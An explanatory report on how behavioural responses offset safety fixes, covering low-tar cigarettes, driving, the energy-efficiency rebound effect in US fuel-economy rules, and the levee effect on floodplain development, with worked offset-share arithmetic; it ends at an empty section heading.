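# Why technical communities underweight behavioural responses to their own safety fixes

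## What is a behavioural response to a safety fix, and when does it cancel the fix?

People who design a protective measure often estimate its benefit by assuming that everyone will behave as before. But people may change their behaviour in response to the measure and lose some of the protection. Low-tar cigarettes are an unusually well-measured case. After researchers tied smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, American manufacturers added filters and redesigned their cigarettes, and over about fifty years the tar that a standard smoking machine drew from them fell by more than 60%. The machine takes a 35-millilitre, two-second puff once a minute. Smokers wanted their usual dose of nicotine, so they took bigger and faster puffs and covered the filter's ventilation holes with their lips or fingers. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low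 Machine-Measured Yields* (2001), smokers who chose to switch to a weaker brand appear to have made up the whole difference in nicotine, inhaling more tar in the process.

A *safety fix* is any technical measure meant to reduce a harm, such as a filter, a levee, a drug or, if congestion counts as a harm, a wider road. Its *direct effect* is what it would achieve if everyone went on behaving as before, and a *fixed-behaviour forecast* counts only that effect. A *behavioural response* is a change in what people, firms or opponents do because the fix exists. The *offset share* is the fraction of the direct effect that the response removes. The fix achieves its full direct effect when the offset share is 0, achieves nothing when it is 1, and leaves the harm larger than before when it is above 1, which is called *backfire*.

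### The arithmetic of an offset

Suppose a fix cuts the harm per use by a fraction r, and use then grows by a fraction g. Total harm becomes (1 − r)(1 + g) times its old level. The direct effect was a cut of r. The extra use puts back g(1 − r), because each additional use carries the new, lower risk. Dividing what comes back by what the fix took away gives

offset share = g(1 − r) / r

and the gain vanishes when g = r / (1 − r).

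For example, people might use a machine a million times a year and suffer 2 injuries per 10,000 uses, or 200 injuries in all. If engineers halve the risk, the fixed-behaviour forecast is 100 fewer injuries. But if people then use the safer machine 30% more, 1.3 million uses at 1 injury per 10,000 produce 130 injuries. The fix has avoided 70 injuries instead of 100, so the offset share is 0.3. Use would have to double to cancel the whole gain.

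Modest improvements are much easier to cancel. If a fix cuts the risk per use by 10%, an 11% increase in use cancels it, since 0.9 × 1.11 is about 1.

| Cut in harm per use | Growth in use that cancels it | Offset share if use grows by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% | 1.9 (backfire) |
| 10% | 11% | 0.9 |
| 25% | 33% | 0.3 |
| 50% | 100% | 0.1 |
| 90% | 900% | 0.01 |

"Use" here stands for any growth in exposure, including harder use of the same thing. One of the experiments that the National Cancer Institute reviews shows the formula at work. Zacny and Stitzer, in 1988, had ten smokers try several brands for five days each. Between a brand rated at 1.0 mg of nicotine and one rated at 0.4 mg, the machine yield drops by 60%. The smokers' blood level of cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, dropped by only 25%, from 252 to 188 nanograms per millilitre. The response therefore removed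 58% of the direct effect. Put differently, the smokers got about 87% more nicotine out of each rated milligram, when they would have needed 150% more to cancel the change altogether. (The Institute also prints a logarithmic formula for compensation, which would give about 68% on the same data. Percentages from different studies are comparable only if the researchers computed them the same way.)

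The Institute argues that short trials understate the response because five days is not long to learn a new way of smoking. In the short experiments it reviews, compensation ranged from 20% to 100%. Frost and colleagues followed 434 smokers for six months, let them pick their own brand within a set range of yields, and estimated 79%, but a ten-week study of 12 smokers found 36%. Both of these longer trials asked people to switch rather than observing people who wanted to.

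Leonard Evans, a traffic-safety researcher, gives road safety's version of the formula in Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991): the actual change in safety equals (1 + f) times the change that engineers calculate, where f is the users' reaction. The offset share is therefore −f. Evans reviewed the literature and found cases across the range of offset shares. In one experiment, drivers waiting to cross in front of an oncoming car had a vehicle with either strong or weak acceleration. The stronger acceleration gave them an extra half second of margin, but they lost 0.37 seconds of it by accepting tighter gaps, an offset share of roughly 0.74.

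Whether a behavioural response cancels a safety fix can depend on which harm one counts. When researchers in Munich randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without anti-lock brakes, the brakes prevented some kinds of crash but seemed to cause others, which completely offset the reduction in the number of crashes. But the added crashes were milder than the ones prevented, so Evans concluded that the brakes reduced harm, though by less than engineers had calculated.

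Evans's clearest example of backfire is the painted pedestrian crossing. Relative to the number of people crossing, cars struck about twice as many pedestrians at 400 painted crossings as at 400 unpainted ones over five years. Evans's explanation is that the paint made pedestrians feel safe without making drivers more careful. That is plausible, but pedestrians weren't randomly assigned to crossings, and people who seek out a painted one may differ from people who don't.

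Behavioural responses can also add to a fix, which makes the offset share negative. Clemson News' *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave* describes a study from early in the COVID-19 pandemic in which people who wore masks outdoors, where no rule required it, kept further from others than people without masks. Selection may explain some of the difference, since cautious people are more likely to do both. Still, the result is a reason to measure whether a response weakens or strengthens a fix rather than assume it.

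### An offset is not always a loss

In the worked example, the fix prevented 30 fewer injuries than forecast because people used the machine 300,000 more times. Presumably they wanted those extra uses. Economists model drivers in much the same way. A driver given better brakes uses part of the improvement to drive faster and keeps the rest as added safety. Crashes fall by less than the engineers calculated, but the driver is better off than if forced to drive as before. The offset share measures the lost protection but not what people got in exchange.

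How far this excuses an offset depends on the case. Evans doubts that drivers make such a trade, since people who stroll from the office to the car park are hardly weighing seconds against the risk of death. The trade is also good overall only if the people who make it understand the risk and bear it themselves. A faster driver may hit someone else. Many smokers took up low-tar cigarettes because they believed them to be safer, and some did so instead of quitting. Those who would otherwise have quit were worse off, and measuring nicotine per cigarette would not reveal that harm.

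### Who responds

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a measure has made an activity safer. The term, familiar since the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car-safety rules, mostly refers to *users* of the fix, such as smokers and drivers. Users can only react to what they notice. Evans knew of no measurable response to a safety change that was invisible to road users, such as a reinforcing beam inside a car door. But anyone can feel better brakes or tyres, and most people will use them.

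*Third parties* may never deal with the fix directly, but they build or invest around it. A developer puts houses on the land behind a new levee, or a firm moves its warehouse to a widened road. This response can take years to show, and it is hard to undo because the houses remain even if the levee turns out to be weaker than people thought.

*Opponents* want the fix to fail, so they look for whatever the designer held constant, whereas users may cancel a fix without meaning to. A spammer, for example, rewrites a message until the filter lets it through. Cigarette manufacturers did something similar with the smoking machine. They put ventilation holes where the machine left them open but a smoker's lips or fingers would easily cover them. The National Cancer Institute concludes from their internal documents that they designed cigarettes around the difference between how the machine smoked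 and how people did. By 1975 one manufacturer had tested its light and regular cigarettes on smokers and found that both delivered the same tar and nicotine.

The remaining kind of responder is an *organism under selection*. An antibiotic kills the susceptible bacteria, the resistant ones survive and multiply, and the drug eventually works less well. This is a response because the drug changes the bacterial population, and a forecast that assumes the population will stay the same will go wrong in the same way as one that assumes drivers will. It is not behaviour in the ordinary sense, because no bacterium notices the drug and decides how to react. Since bacteria can't be warned, fined or persuaded as drivers can, the only thing left to change is how people use the drug.

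Many fixes disappoint even though nothing responds to them. *The application of system dynamics modelling to environmental health decision-making and policy* gives the example of British homes that builders made more airtight to save energy, which exposed the people inside to more radon, a radioactive gas. This was a physical side effect, because the radon would have built up even if the residents had gone on living exactly as before. System-dynamics researchers such as John Sterman use the term policy resistance to cover both side effects and behavioural responses. It means the tendency of policies to achieve little or to create new problems. This report concerns only mistakes about how people and other things adapt, so it leaves out physical side effects like the radon.

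### Three ways to underweight a response

A large offset does not by itself show that anyone forecast badly. Evans uses the "expected" benefit of a measure to mean its benefit if users did not respond, even where he knows enough to expect a response. An engineer may publish such a figure as one part of a forecast and say so. *Underweighting* means leaving a response out of the forecast itself, or counting it as smaller than the evidence available at the time suggested. It covers three different failures, and to tell them apart we need to know what was on record at the time, whether the calculation had any term for the response, and how big that term was compared with the measurements. Forecasts for low-tar cigarettes went through something like all three failures.

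Failing to foresee a behavioural response is most forgivable when nobody knew to expect it, so it matters who knew and whether the forecasters could have found out. In the 1960s, public-health authorities recommended low-tar cigarettes because they reasoned, soundly, that less tar should mean less cancer. The National Cancer Institute says they "failed to appreciate" how actively addicted smokers would protect their nicotine intake. They could have found out by measuring some smokers. The Institute also cites a March 1961 memo by Hugh Wakeham, of the manufacturer Philip Morris, as evidence that the industry already expected smokers to compensate. Sometimes researchers miss the response because of how they frame the problem. *Systems approaches in public health* (2025) observes that systems studies usually map what causes a problem, such as the energy intake behind obesity, and seldom how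 the system might react to the remedy.

A response that people knew about and left out of the calculation is harder to excuse. The U.S. Surgeon General (1981) wrote that compensation by deeper inhalation "has been demonstrated". Cigarette advertisements kept carrying the machine ratings, under guidance that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had issued in 1966. The FTC (2008) did not propose withdrawing the guidance until July 2008, when it named smoker compensation as the primary reason that the ratings misled people. It withdrew the guidance later that year.

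A review in the National Cancer Institute's 1996 monograph on the test has a narrower omission. It adjusted its figures to a per-cigarette basis, reasoning that the test isn't to blame if people smoke more cigarettes. That is reasonable for judging the test, but a forecast of disease has to count the extra cigarettes. In the five studies of the main review, smokers of weaker brands averaged 15% more cigarettes a day, which is enough to cancel any true reduction per cigarette of up to 13%.

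Finally, forecasters may account for the response but underestimate it. Official reviewers in 1981 and 1996 acknowledged compensation but still concluded, according to the National Cancer Institute, that switching to low-yield cigarettes probably lowered the risk of lung cancer somewhat, provided that smokers did not smoke more cigarettes a day. By 2001 the Institute could find no benefit to public health from fifty years of design changes. Whether the earlier reviewers underweighted the response or were simply wrong depends on the evidence they had. In 1981, several epidemiological studies had found less lung cancer among smokers of low-yield cigarettes, and it was not yet clear how far these smokers differed from others in health habits or in the number of cigarettes they smoked. The 1996 reviewers had less excuse, because Benowitz and colleagues had reported in 1983 that smokers of low-yield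 cigarettes took in no less nicotine than other smokers.

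## Did efficiency engineers overlook people who use more energy once it costs less?

Some engineers did, but the regulators who set American fuel-economy standards have allowed for extra driving for years and have argued about how much to expect. A more efficient car or boiler makes each mile or warm evening cheaper, so people tend to drive more or heat their homes more. The extra energy use is called the *rebound effect*. The economist William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, so efficiency engineers had less excuse for overlooking it than public-health officials in the 1960s, who could say that nobody had warned them how smokers would compensate.

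### From one car to a whole economy

Suppose a driver covers 12,000 miles a year in a car that does 25 miles per gallon, and burns 480 gallons. A car that does 50 miles per gallon would burn 240 over the same distance, directly saving 240 gallons. But the fuel for each mile now costs half as much, so the driver may drive more. How much more depends on the *elasticity* of driving, the percentage change in miles for each 1% change in the cost of a mile. If the elasticity is −0.1, halving the cost multiplies the miles by 0.5 to the power of −0.1, or about 1.07. The driver then covers roughly 12,860 miles and burns 257 gallons, so the saving is 223 gallons, about 7% less than if the driver had not driven more.

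Economists would still call this a 10% rebound. They use the elasticity as the rebound figure because, for small improvements, it almost equals the share of the energy savings offset by extra use. The two differ more when the improvement is as large as a doubling.

The extra driving is *direct* rebound. *Indirect* rebound comes from spending the money saved on fuel on other things that take energy to provide, such as clothes, restaurants or flights. At $3 a gallon, 223 gallons are worth about $670 a year, and if the efficient car costs $300 a year more to own, the driver has $370 left to spend. Indirect rebound is usually modest because energy is a small part of what people pay for. NRDC's *How Bad Ideas Keep Rebounding Into Public Discourse*, a defence of efficiency policy by an American environmental group, puts energy's share of spending at 6% to 8% at most. At 8%, the $370 pays for about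 $30 of energy, equal to 10 gallons of fuel, which raises the offset share in the example from 7% to 11%.

Borenstein (2013), in *A Microeconomic Framework for Evaluating Energy Efficiency Rebound And Some Implications*, separates the effects of being richer (income effects) from the effects of driving being cheaper relative to other things (substitution effects). Borenstein uses this distinction to show that most discussions of rebound overlook the fact that money spent on extra driving would otherwise have gone to something else that also used energy. (The $370 above allows for this, as it is what remains after the driver has paid for the extra miles.) Rebound can even be negative, because someone who pays more for an efficient furnace than it will ever save is poorer as a result and may use less energy elsewhere.

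The income effect is smaller when energy is priced above what it costs to supply. Borenstein imagines a household that pays its utility $10 for gas that costs $6 to supply. If the household doesn't burn that gas, it saves $10, but other customers or the shareholders must cover the $4 that would have gone towards the utility's fixed costs, so only $6 is new wealth. From rough calculations for cars and lighting, Borenstein concludes that backfire is unlikely but that rebound probably offsets a significant part of the savings.

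*Economy-wide* rebound is harder to work out. If millions of drivers burn less fuel, its price falls and other people burn more. Firms also change how they operate. *Understanding Energy Efficiency Rebound*, the Breakthrough Institute's interview with the energy analyst Harry Saunders, describes a warehouse owner who can afford forklifts once they need less fuel, and who uses them to replace handcarts that needed none. A metal producer with a more efficient process may find it profitable to work poorer ores, which take more energy per ton. Some products would hardly exist without efficiency, since few people would own a laptop that drew as much power as an old mainframe.

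### Why efficiency advocates resisted

Jevons argued that better steam engines would increase the use of coal, because they would make steam power cheap enough for more purposes. Economists kept discussing the problem until the middle of the twentieth century, according to *The history of energy efficiency in economics* (2023). From the 1970s they concentrated on the "energy efficiency gap", the puzzle of why people don't buy equipment that would pay for itself. Researchers who think people buy too little efficiency will naturally study how to get them to buy more, which may be one reason economists neglected rebound just as governments began to regulate cars and appliances.

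Daniel Khazzoom revived the idea in 1980. By Saunders's account, Khazzoom showed analytically that mandatory standards for household appliances would save far less energy than claimed. Leonard Brookes went further, predicting that efficiency gains always end up increasing energy use. He hated the word "rebound" because it suggests that some of the saving remains.

The best-known advocate on the other side was Amory Lovins, who in the late 1970s combined radical efficiency with wind and solar power in what he called the soft energy path. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Energy Rebound Battle* quotes him describing efficiency as "a lunch you get paid to eat". Saunders, an opponent, says that Lovins extended the savings of particular firms to the whole economy and ignored rebound. But Saunders weakens this charge a little by also complaining that Lovins kept citing a 2000 review by Lorna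 Greening, David Greene and Carmen Difiglio, which found that rebound was "very low to moderate". Anyone who relies on such a review has considered the response and judged it to be small, which may not be a failing and is different from never having thought of it.

Saunders had reached the problem independently. In 1989 he added energy to a standard model of economic growth, raised its efficiency and watched energy use go up. He suspected a coding error, but got the same answer when he worked through the algebra. In a 1992 paper he named the result the Khazzoom-Brookes postulate. The result depended on the strong assumption that firms can swap energy for labour, machines and materials without limit. When Saunders tried equations that made swapping harder, the rebound changed. Because an analyst could get a large or small rebound by choosing the equation, the theory alone couldn't settle who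 was right.

Efficiency advocates had some evidence that this response was small. In the 1990s, studies of insulated homes and efficient appliances in rich countries found that people used only a little more heat and light. Few people want their homes at 90°F, even when heating is cheap.

They also had a lot to lose by admitting that rebound was large. *The Energy Rebound Battle*, whose author works for the Breakthrough Institute and sides with Saunders, points out that efficiency let politicians promise lower emissions without higher bills. In most scenarios for limiting climate change, efficiency supplied 40% or more of the emissions cuts. Environmental groups that hoped for a world run entirely on renewable energy needed energy demand to fall a lot. Admitting to a large rebound would have made all of this harder, and opponents of efficiency policy would have quoted the admission.

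In 2000 the energy economist Lee Schipper edited a special issue of the journal *Energy Policy* on rebound. In the introduction, Schipper compared rebound to the Loch Ness monster, which people keep reporting and nobody can confirm, but also put it at 10% to 40%, depending on the sector and the economy. Schipper was a leading sceptic, yet accepted an offset too large for a careful forecaster to leave out.

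### The quarrel of 2011

In February 2011 Jesse Jenkins, Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger of the Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank, published a literature review. They concluded that rebound across the economy could erode much of the expected saving from efficiency, and in some cases all of it. NRDC replied that rebounds were small, were getting smaller, and had been included in most energy models since the 1970s.

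NRDC's most striking evidence came from California. Over forty years, electricity use per person there fell relative to the rest of the country by four times the total savings that planners had predicted from individual policies. That is hard to reconcile with backfire. But it is a poor measure of rebound, because such a large fall probably had causes besides the policies, and those could have hidden a sizeable rebound.

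The Breakthrough Institute relied heavily on a study by Saunders, one of its senior fellows. He fitted a flexible model to data on 30 sectors of the American economy and estimated that producers put about 60% of their efficiency savings back into production. In six sectors, including electric utilities, primary metals and mining, he estimated that efficiency gains increased energy use. The study mattered because earlier ones had mostly looked at households, while about two-thirds of energy goes into making and moving goods and providing services.

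Cullenward and Koomey, in *Everyone makes mistakes on the rebound*, count 25 citations of this study in the 2011 report, which came out before any journal had published the study. They mainly object to the price data. A firm decides whether to use more energy based on the price it pays for the next unit, which varies between industries and states, but Saunders had national averages. They conclude that the high estimates are "wholly without support".

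Saunders published the study in 2013 and, after this criticism, reran the analysis with a wide range of energy prices. The result barely changed, according to Issues in Science and Technology, which also reports that the critics had to withdraw an earlier charge that Saunders had used the money value of energy rather than physical quantities. The rerun addresses part of the objection, but the analysis still lacks records of what each industry paid in each place, so the 60% remains much less certain than the household estimates.

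Saunders also points to studies of much longer periods. He and Jeff Tsao found that over three centuries people used the entire efficiency gain in lighting to get more light, a rebound of 100%. Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson found rebounds of 60% to 70% for lighting and transport in Britain over 150 to 200 years. But people became far richer over those centuries and would have wanted more light anyway. Even *The Energy Rebound Battle* concedes that no econometric model can tell us how much light we would use today if we had only candles and hog fat to burn.

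The two camps disagreed less than their language suggested. Cullenward and Koomey agree that policymakers shouldn't ignore rebound, but think it is unlikely to remove most of the expected savings. In *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2016) found little support for backfire, but wrote that economists understand economy-wide rebound poorly, especially where efficiency leads to new inventions and faster growth. By 2015 Wagner, then the top economist at the Environmental Defense Fund, which had long supported efficiency, was putting rebound at 20% to 60%.

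Brookes's claim that efficiency always backfires looks wrong, and so does any forecast that assumes no rebound. A reader might say that estimates from American homes are least reliable for poorer countries. Saunders cites a Chinese study that found a rebound of 107% in passenger transport between 1992 and 2010. People who can barely afford to travel have much more unmet demand than people who already drive everywhere.

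### The rebound figure in American car rules

American fuel-economy forecasts account for people driving more when fuel costs less per mile. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the standards, first estimates how much people would drive in any case and uses that same total for every standard it compares. It then adds miles according to how much each standard lowers the fuel cost of a mile. Regulators have included this extra driving, known as rebound, in their calculations for years, and *The Rebound Effect* (2012) reported that the most common figure was 10%.

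In August 2018 the Trump administration proposed to roll back the standards for cars built from 2020 to 2026, and its analysts doubled their estimate of the rebound to 20%. They highlighted work by the economist Ken Small and coauthors, which had found a rebound of 18% for 2000 to 2009, according to Resources' *Missing Fuel Cost Savings*. In a formal comment, *The Rebound Effect of Fuel Economy Standards*, Gillingham accused the agencies of inflating the estimate through a biased review. In *The Rebound Effect and the Proposed Rollback of U.S. Fuel Economy Standards* (2020), Gillingham then argued that recent research supported a central figure closer to 10%, though with wide uncertainty.

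NHTSA returned to a rebound estimate of 10% in its 2022 rule and kept it in 2024. It reasoned that rebound declines as people grow richer, because their time becomes worth more and cheap fuel affects their driving less. It also reasoned that each further gain in fuel economy reduces the cost of driving a mile by less. The agency gave most weight to recent American studies that used odometer readings and measured how drivers respond to fuel economy itself rather than to fuel prices. Those studies supported a range of 5% to 15%.

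In December 2025, NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025), a proposal to weaken the standards again, raised the rebound estimate to 15%. The agency now described the decline in rebound as speculation about "trends that have yet to manifest". It cited a meta-analysis of 74 studies that found an average rebound of about 20% for road transport, and about 32% in the long run. The proposal also says NHTSA historically used 15% to 20% until 2022, but this omits the 10% it used before the 2018 proposal.

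NHTSA admits that its reviews for the 2022 and 2024 rules had found much the same range of estimates, but it changed which studies it trusted. The table applies the competing figures to the car from the earlier example, which would save 240 gallons a year if its owner drove no more than before.

| Rebound figure | Where it appears | Extra miles a year | Gallons saved a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Rule before 2018; rules of 2022 and 2024 | 860 | 223 |
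| 15% | 2025 proposal | 1,320 | 214 |
| 20% | 2018 proposal | 1,780 | 204 |
| 30% | Middle of the full range NHTSA found in 2025 | 2,770 | 185 |

Whether the rebound is 10% or 20% makes little difference to fuel savings, because the car saves more than 200 gallons either way. But doubling the rebound doubles the extra miles driven, and more driving means more crashes and congestion, a drawback of fuel-economy standards that the economist Linn also stresses. The 2018 analysis linked the existing standards to more than 12,000 additional deaths over the lifetimes of the vehicles, and the assumed rebound was the largest contributor. A modest change in that assumption could therefore make a fuel-saving rule look dangerous. Both times an administration set out to weaken the standards, the assumed rebound went up, though it stayed within the wide range of respectable estimates.

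By 2026 the government was dismantling much of the regulation that these forecasts had supported. The Environmental Protection Agency analysed the removal of all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles (EPA, 2026). On 25 September the NHTSA administrator signed the final fuel-economy rule, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (NHTSA, 2026). Regulators had projected that new vehicles would average 50.4 miles per gallon in model year 2031, but they now expect 34.9 (CBS News, *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards*, 2026).

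While economists argued over how drivers responded to the standards, car manufacturers had responded too. The standards were looser for light trucks than for passenger cars. NHTSA's 2025 proposal says that manufacturers almost stopped making station wagons, which counted as cars, and sold minivans and crossovers, which counted as trucks. Even a good estimate of how far people drive would not have revealed this change, which the agency calls unanticipated. NHTSA was arguing for weaker standards and had a motive to dwell on their side effects, but the incentive was clear enough from the rules. Cigarette makers had designed their product around a smoking machine in much the same way.

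### When the forecast fails for other reasons

Evaluations of efficiency programmes keep finding smaller savings than engineers projected. With home insulation, it is easy to blame residents for the shortfall. Rebound is an obvious possible cause, because a family in a draughty house may keep it warmer once heating costs less.

*Decomposing the Wedge between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs* (Christensen, Francisco and colleagues, 2023) examines why homes in the Illinois Home Weatherization Assistance Program saved less energy than projected. It uses an event study, estimated with machine learning, to track how energy use changed around the date of the work on each house. Errors in the engineering models explained up to 41% of the gap, mainly because the models overestimated what wall insulation would save. Differences in workmanship could explain 43%, while rebound,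 in which people use more energy once it costs less, could explain only 6%.

That 6% is a share of the shortfall, so the offset share may be smaller still. If engineers project that a house will save 100 units of energy and it saves 60, attributing the whole shortfall to the residents gives an offset share of 0.4. On the Illinois percentages, however, rebound accounts for only 2.4 of the missing 40 units. If the residents hadn't changed their behaviour, the work would have saved 62.4 units, so the engineers overestimated its direct effect, and the true offset share is 2.4 / 62.4, or about 0.04.

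These percentages come from one state's programme, and rebound may be larger where people could previously afford to heat only one room. But a forecast that assumes fixed behaviour can be badly wrong even when behaviour barely changes, so a forecasting error doesn't show that engineers overlooked a response unless someone has measured the response itself. In Illinois, persuading every family to turn the thermostat back down would have closed about a sixteenth of the gap between forecast and actual savings, while consistently good workmanship might have closed more than two-fifths.

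## Do levees raise flood losses by drawing people behind them?

Levees seem to draw building onto floodplains, but there is much less evidence that this raises average flood losses above what they would have been without a levee. A levee is a raised bank, usually of earth, that keeps a river off the land beside it. The *levee effect* is the extra building or lower preparedness that results from this protection. Unlike direct rebound, it comes in large part from third parties, such as developers and house buyers.

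Levees do stop floods. Winona, Minnesota, has 25,000 people on a few square miles beside the Mississippi. The river rose above flood stage in 10 of the 26 years after the town finished its levee, according to Scientific American's *Levees and the illusion of Flood Control*. High bluffs hem the town in, leaving little room for new building that could offset the levee's benefit. This levee effect matters more where a levee opens up empty land.

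### Gilbert White's argument

*Human Adjustment to Floods*, the geographer Gilbert White's doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago, is the classic statement of the problem. "Floods are 'acts of God,' but flood losses are largely acts of man," White (1945) wrote. Floods were then destroying at least $75 million of American property a year. In most places the rivers had changed little, but people had moved onto land that flooded. The federal government had been paying for flood protection across the country since 1936, and White argued that this encouraged newcomers to settle on floodplains that might otherwise have stayed empty.

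White also showed how much preparation could save. He describes two shopkeepers in a town on the Ohio River, with similar businesses at the same elevation, who both heard the flood forecast in 1936. One spent $200 to truck the stock to higher ground within six hours. The other stacked it above the predicted crest, and lost $3,000 of goods when the river rose several feet above the forecast. White thought emergency measures could cut average losses in most towns by at least 15%, and by as much as half in favourable conditions.

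Levees make floods less frequent, so the people behind them get fewer reminders to prepare. If the yearly chance of a flood is 5%, a resident has about a 21% chance of going thirty years without one. If a levee cuts the yearly chance to 1%, the chance of going thirty years without a flood rises to about 74%.

*The Safe Development Paradox in Flood Risk Management* (Breen, Kebede and König, 2022) names White as the first of many scholars to show that flood protection can increase exposure to floods. White was more cautious about levees than this suggests. He wrote that they "apparently do not cause major changes in land use in urban areas", and he gave New Orleans, which carried on business with the river high above its streets, as an example of a wise adjustment. He suspected reservoirs and channel improvements, rather than levees, of raising average losses, and he called the evidence for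 that "meager". His particular worry about levees was that a river that overtops one does the maximum damage, whereas a reservoir or a deeper channel still partly reduces a flood that exceeds its capacity.

In the late 1950s White led a team of six that used aerial photographs and building counts to study how cities were spreading over floodplains. By then the government had spent $4 billion on flood protection over 21 years. *The rush to build below the flood marks* was a magazine article about the team's findings.

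### How much building would cancel a levee?

Suppose $100 million of property stands on a floodplain with a 5% chance of flooding each year, and a flood would destroy all of it. The average loss is $5 million a year. A levee that cuts the yearly chance to 1% reduces the average loss to $1 million, so it directly saves $4 million a year. Each new building behind the levee then offsets some of that saving.

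| Property behind the levee | Average yearly loss | Offset share | Loss when a flood comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 million | 0 | $100 million |
| $200 million | $2 million | 0.25 | $200 million |
| $300 million | $3 million | 0.5 | $300 million |
| $500 million | $5 million | 1 | $500 million |
| $600 million | $6 million | 1.25 (backfire) | $600 million |

Average losses return to their old level once the property has grown fivefold, and the rare flood then destroys five times as much as before. Only growth that the levee causes should count towards that fivefold increase, so if the town would have doubled in size anyway, it would have to grow tenfold before the levee stopped reducing average losses. If the levee made property grow 2% a year faster than it otherwise would, the extra growth would take about 81 years to offset the levee's reduction in average losses.

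Other changes could cancel the levee's benefit sooner. If residents used to halve their losses by moving their goods, and stop because they trust the levee, each flood does twice the damage and the property needs to grow only two and a half times. White thought that few small property owners made such preparations in the first place, which would make this effect smaller. Neighbours can also make a levee less effective. In the Illinois and Yazoo river valleys, levee districts built in competition with each other and left the water less room, which raised flood crests several feet above the height engineers had expected.

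The levee still has value at an offset share of 1, because the town now has five times as much property for the same average loss. But one loss of $500 million is harder to recover from than five losses of $100 million spread over a century. Private insurers struggled with such concentrated losses. White reports that more than 30 American companies were selling flood cover by 1927, when that year's floods drove them out of the business.

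### What researchers have measured

The broadest test covers thousands of American levee systems and about 70 years of annual land-use data. In *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared how fast the urban area grew before and after each levee was built, both on the protected floodplain and in the surrounding county. Growth sped up more on the protected land than in the county as a whole, and the pattern was stronger in the central and western states. Results varied a lot, and in some counties urban growth slowed after the levee was built.

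Ding and colleagues also found that the effect later reversed, and they suggest that floodplain regulation was responsible. That is plausible, but land behind an old levee also fills up, which would slow building even without regulation. Slower building also doesn't move people out of the houses already there.

Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, also found that protected land urbanised faster after levee construction than unprotected land did. Longenecker (2019), in *Evaluating the effects of induced development on flood hazards and losses*, used a difference-in-differences design to study homes in a group of American cities. The design compares the change on leveed land after construction with the change over the same years on land without levees outside the floodplain. Levees were associated with a higher value of housing at risk.

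Longenecker also found a legal reason for lower preparedness. Federal rules require many owners on mapped floodplains to buy flood insurance, but once the authorities accredit a levee, the owners behind it no longer have to. Some people behind levees may be uninsured because the government has told them they don't need insurance, rather than because they are complacent. The exemption also complicates the idea that regulation reversed the levee effect, since it makes protected land cheaper to live on.

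The boundary of a mapped floodplain may attract building much as levees do. American flood maps mark the area with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year, known as the 100-year floodplain, and people who build just outside it avoid the insurance requirement and the stricter building standards. Georgina Sanchez and colleagues (2024) compared these maps with development data for more than 2,300 counties. As much as 24% of all development in the country was within 250 metres of a 100-year floodplain, according to *How the 'Safe Development Paradox' Shapes Risky Floodplain Growth*, a summary from the Association of State Floodplain Managers. In the study's simulations, that share rises until at least 2060 unless policy changes.

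The 24% does not measure how much building the maps caused, because some of those houses would have been built without them. People like to live near water, and Sanchez points out that in mountainous places such as western North Carolina, the flat land that developers want is often beside streams.

The evidence on preparedness comes mostly from surveys and is mixed. Gissing and colleagues (2018) and Richert and colleagues (2019) found that people in protected areas tend to take fewer precautions than people in unprotected ones. Dufty and colleagues (2022) found residents who thought their risk was low but were no less prepared, judging by their insurance and emergency plans. Starominski-Uehara (2021) interviewed householders living below a dam in Brisbane who remembered earlier disasters, did not feel safe and kept taking precautions.

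Most of the published evidence supports the levee effect. Fusinato, Kobiyama and de Brito (2026), in *When risk reduction backfires*, reviewed 56 case studies of levees and other protective measures. About 39 reported conclusive evidence that protection had led to more building, less preparation or greater damage in extreme floods, and only 3 found the effect absent or counteracted. The count is weak evidence of how large the effect usually is, and researchers probably choose places where they already suspect it. Fusinato and colleagues call the evidence fragmented and object that 43% of the studies looked only at how many people or buildings were exposed, which can't show whether those people had become less careful or how much a flood would cost them.

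### Which came first, the levee or the houses?

Governments don't choose sites for levees at random. They may build where a town is already growing and would have kept growing without the levee. Ding and colleagues compared the protected land with the rest of the county, which accounts for county-wide growth but not for whatever made that land worth protecting.

People may also build houses on a floodplain because they expect a levee. White saw this in the Yazoo backwater area of Mississippi, where speculators had bought large tracts in the hope that the government would protect them. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the general argument in 1977. Suppose it would be best if nobody lived on a floodplain, but worth protecting people once they do. Then people won't believe a government that says it won't build a levee, because they know it will build one if enough of them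 move in.

Ouazad and Kahn (2025), in *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, tried to isolate the effect of the works that followed the Flood Control Act of 1936. They compared neighbourhoods on either side of the boundary of leveed areas from 1940 to 2010. The neighbourhoods that later got levees had started out poorer and less densely populated, so some of their growth could have been catching up. After the Act, house prices rose on the protected side relative to the unprotected side. Whether population density rose or fell depended on how they set up the analysis.

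This is the most careful of the American comparisons, and it leaves the central claim uncertain. A rise in house prices shows that buyers valued the protection, but higher prices don't by themselves put more property at risk of flooding. Part of a house's price is the value of its land, which a flood usually doesn't destroy.

Ouazad and Kahn also simulated governments that can and can't commit themselves in advance. In their model, a government that can commit builds a levee system and then lets it gradually wear out, because a promise to maintain it would attract more people. A government that can't commit builds a much larger system, and three to four times as many people move into the floodplain. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how people choose where to live. They suggest, though, that a forecast for a single levee could miss much of the response, because people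 react to what they expect the government to do next. Breen and colleagues call the resulting cycle a lock-in, in which more people behind the defences create a need for higher defences.

### What the Corps of Engineers counted

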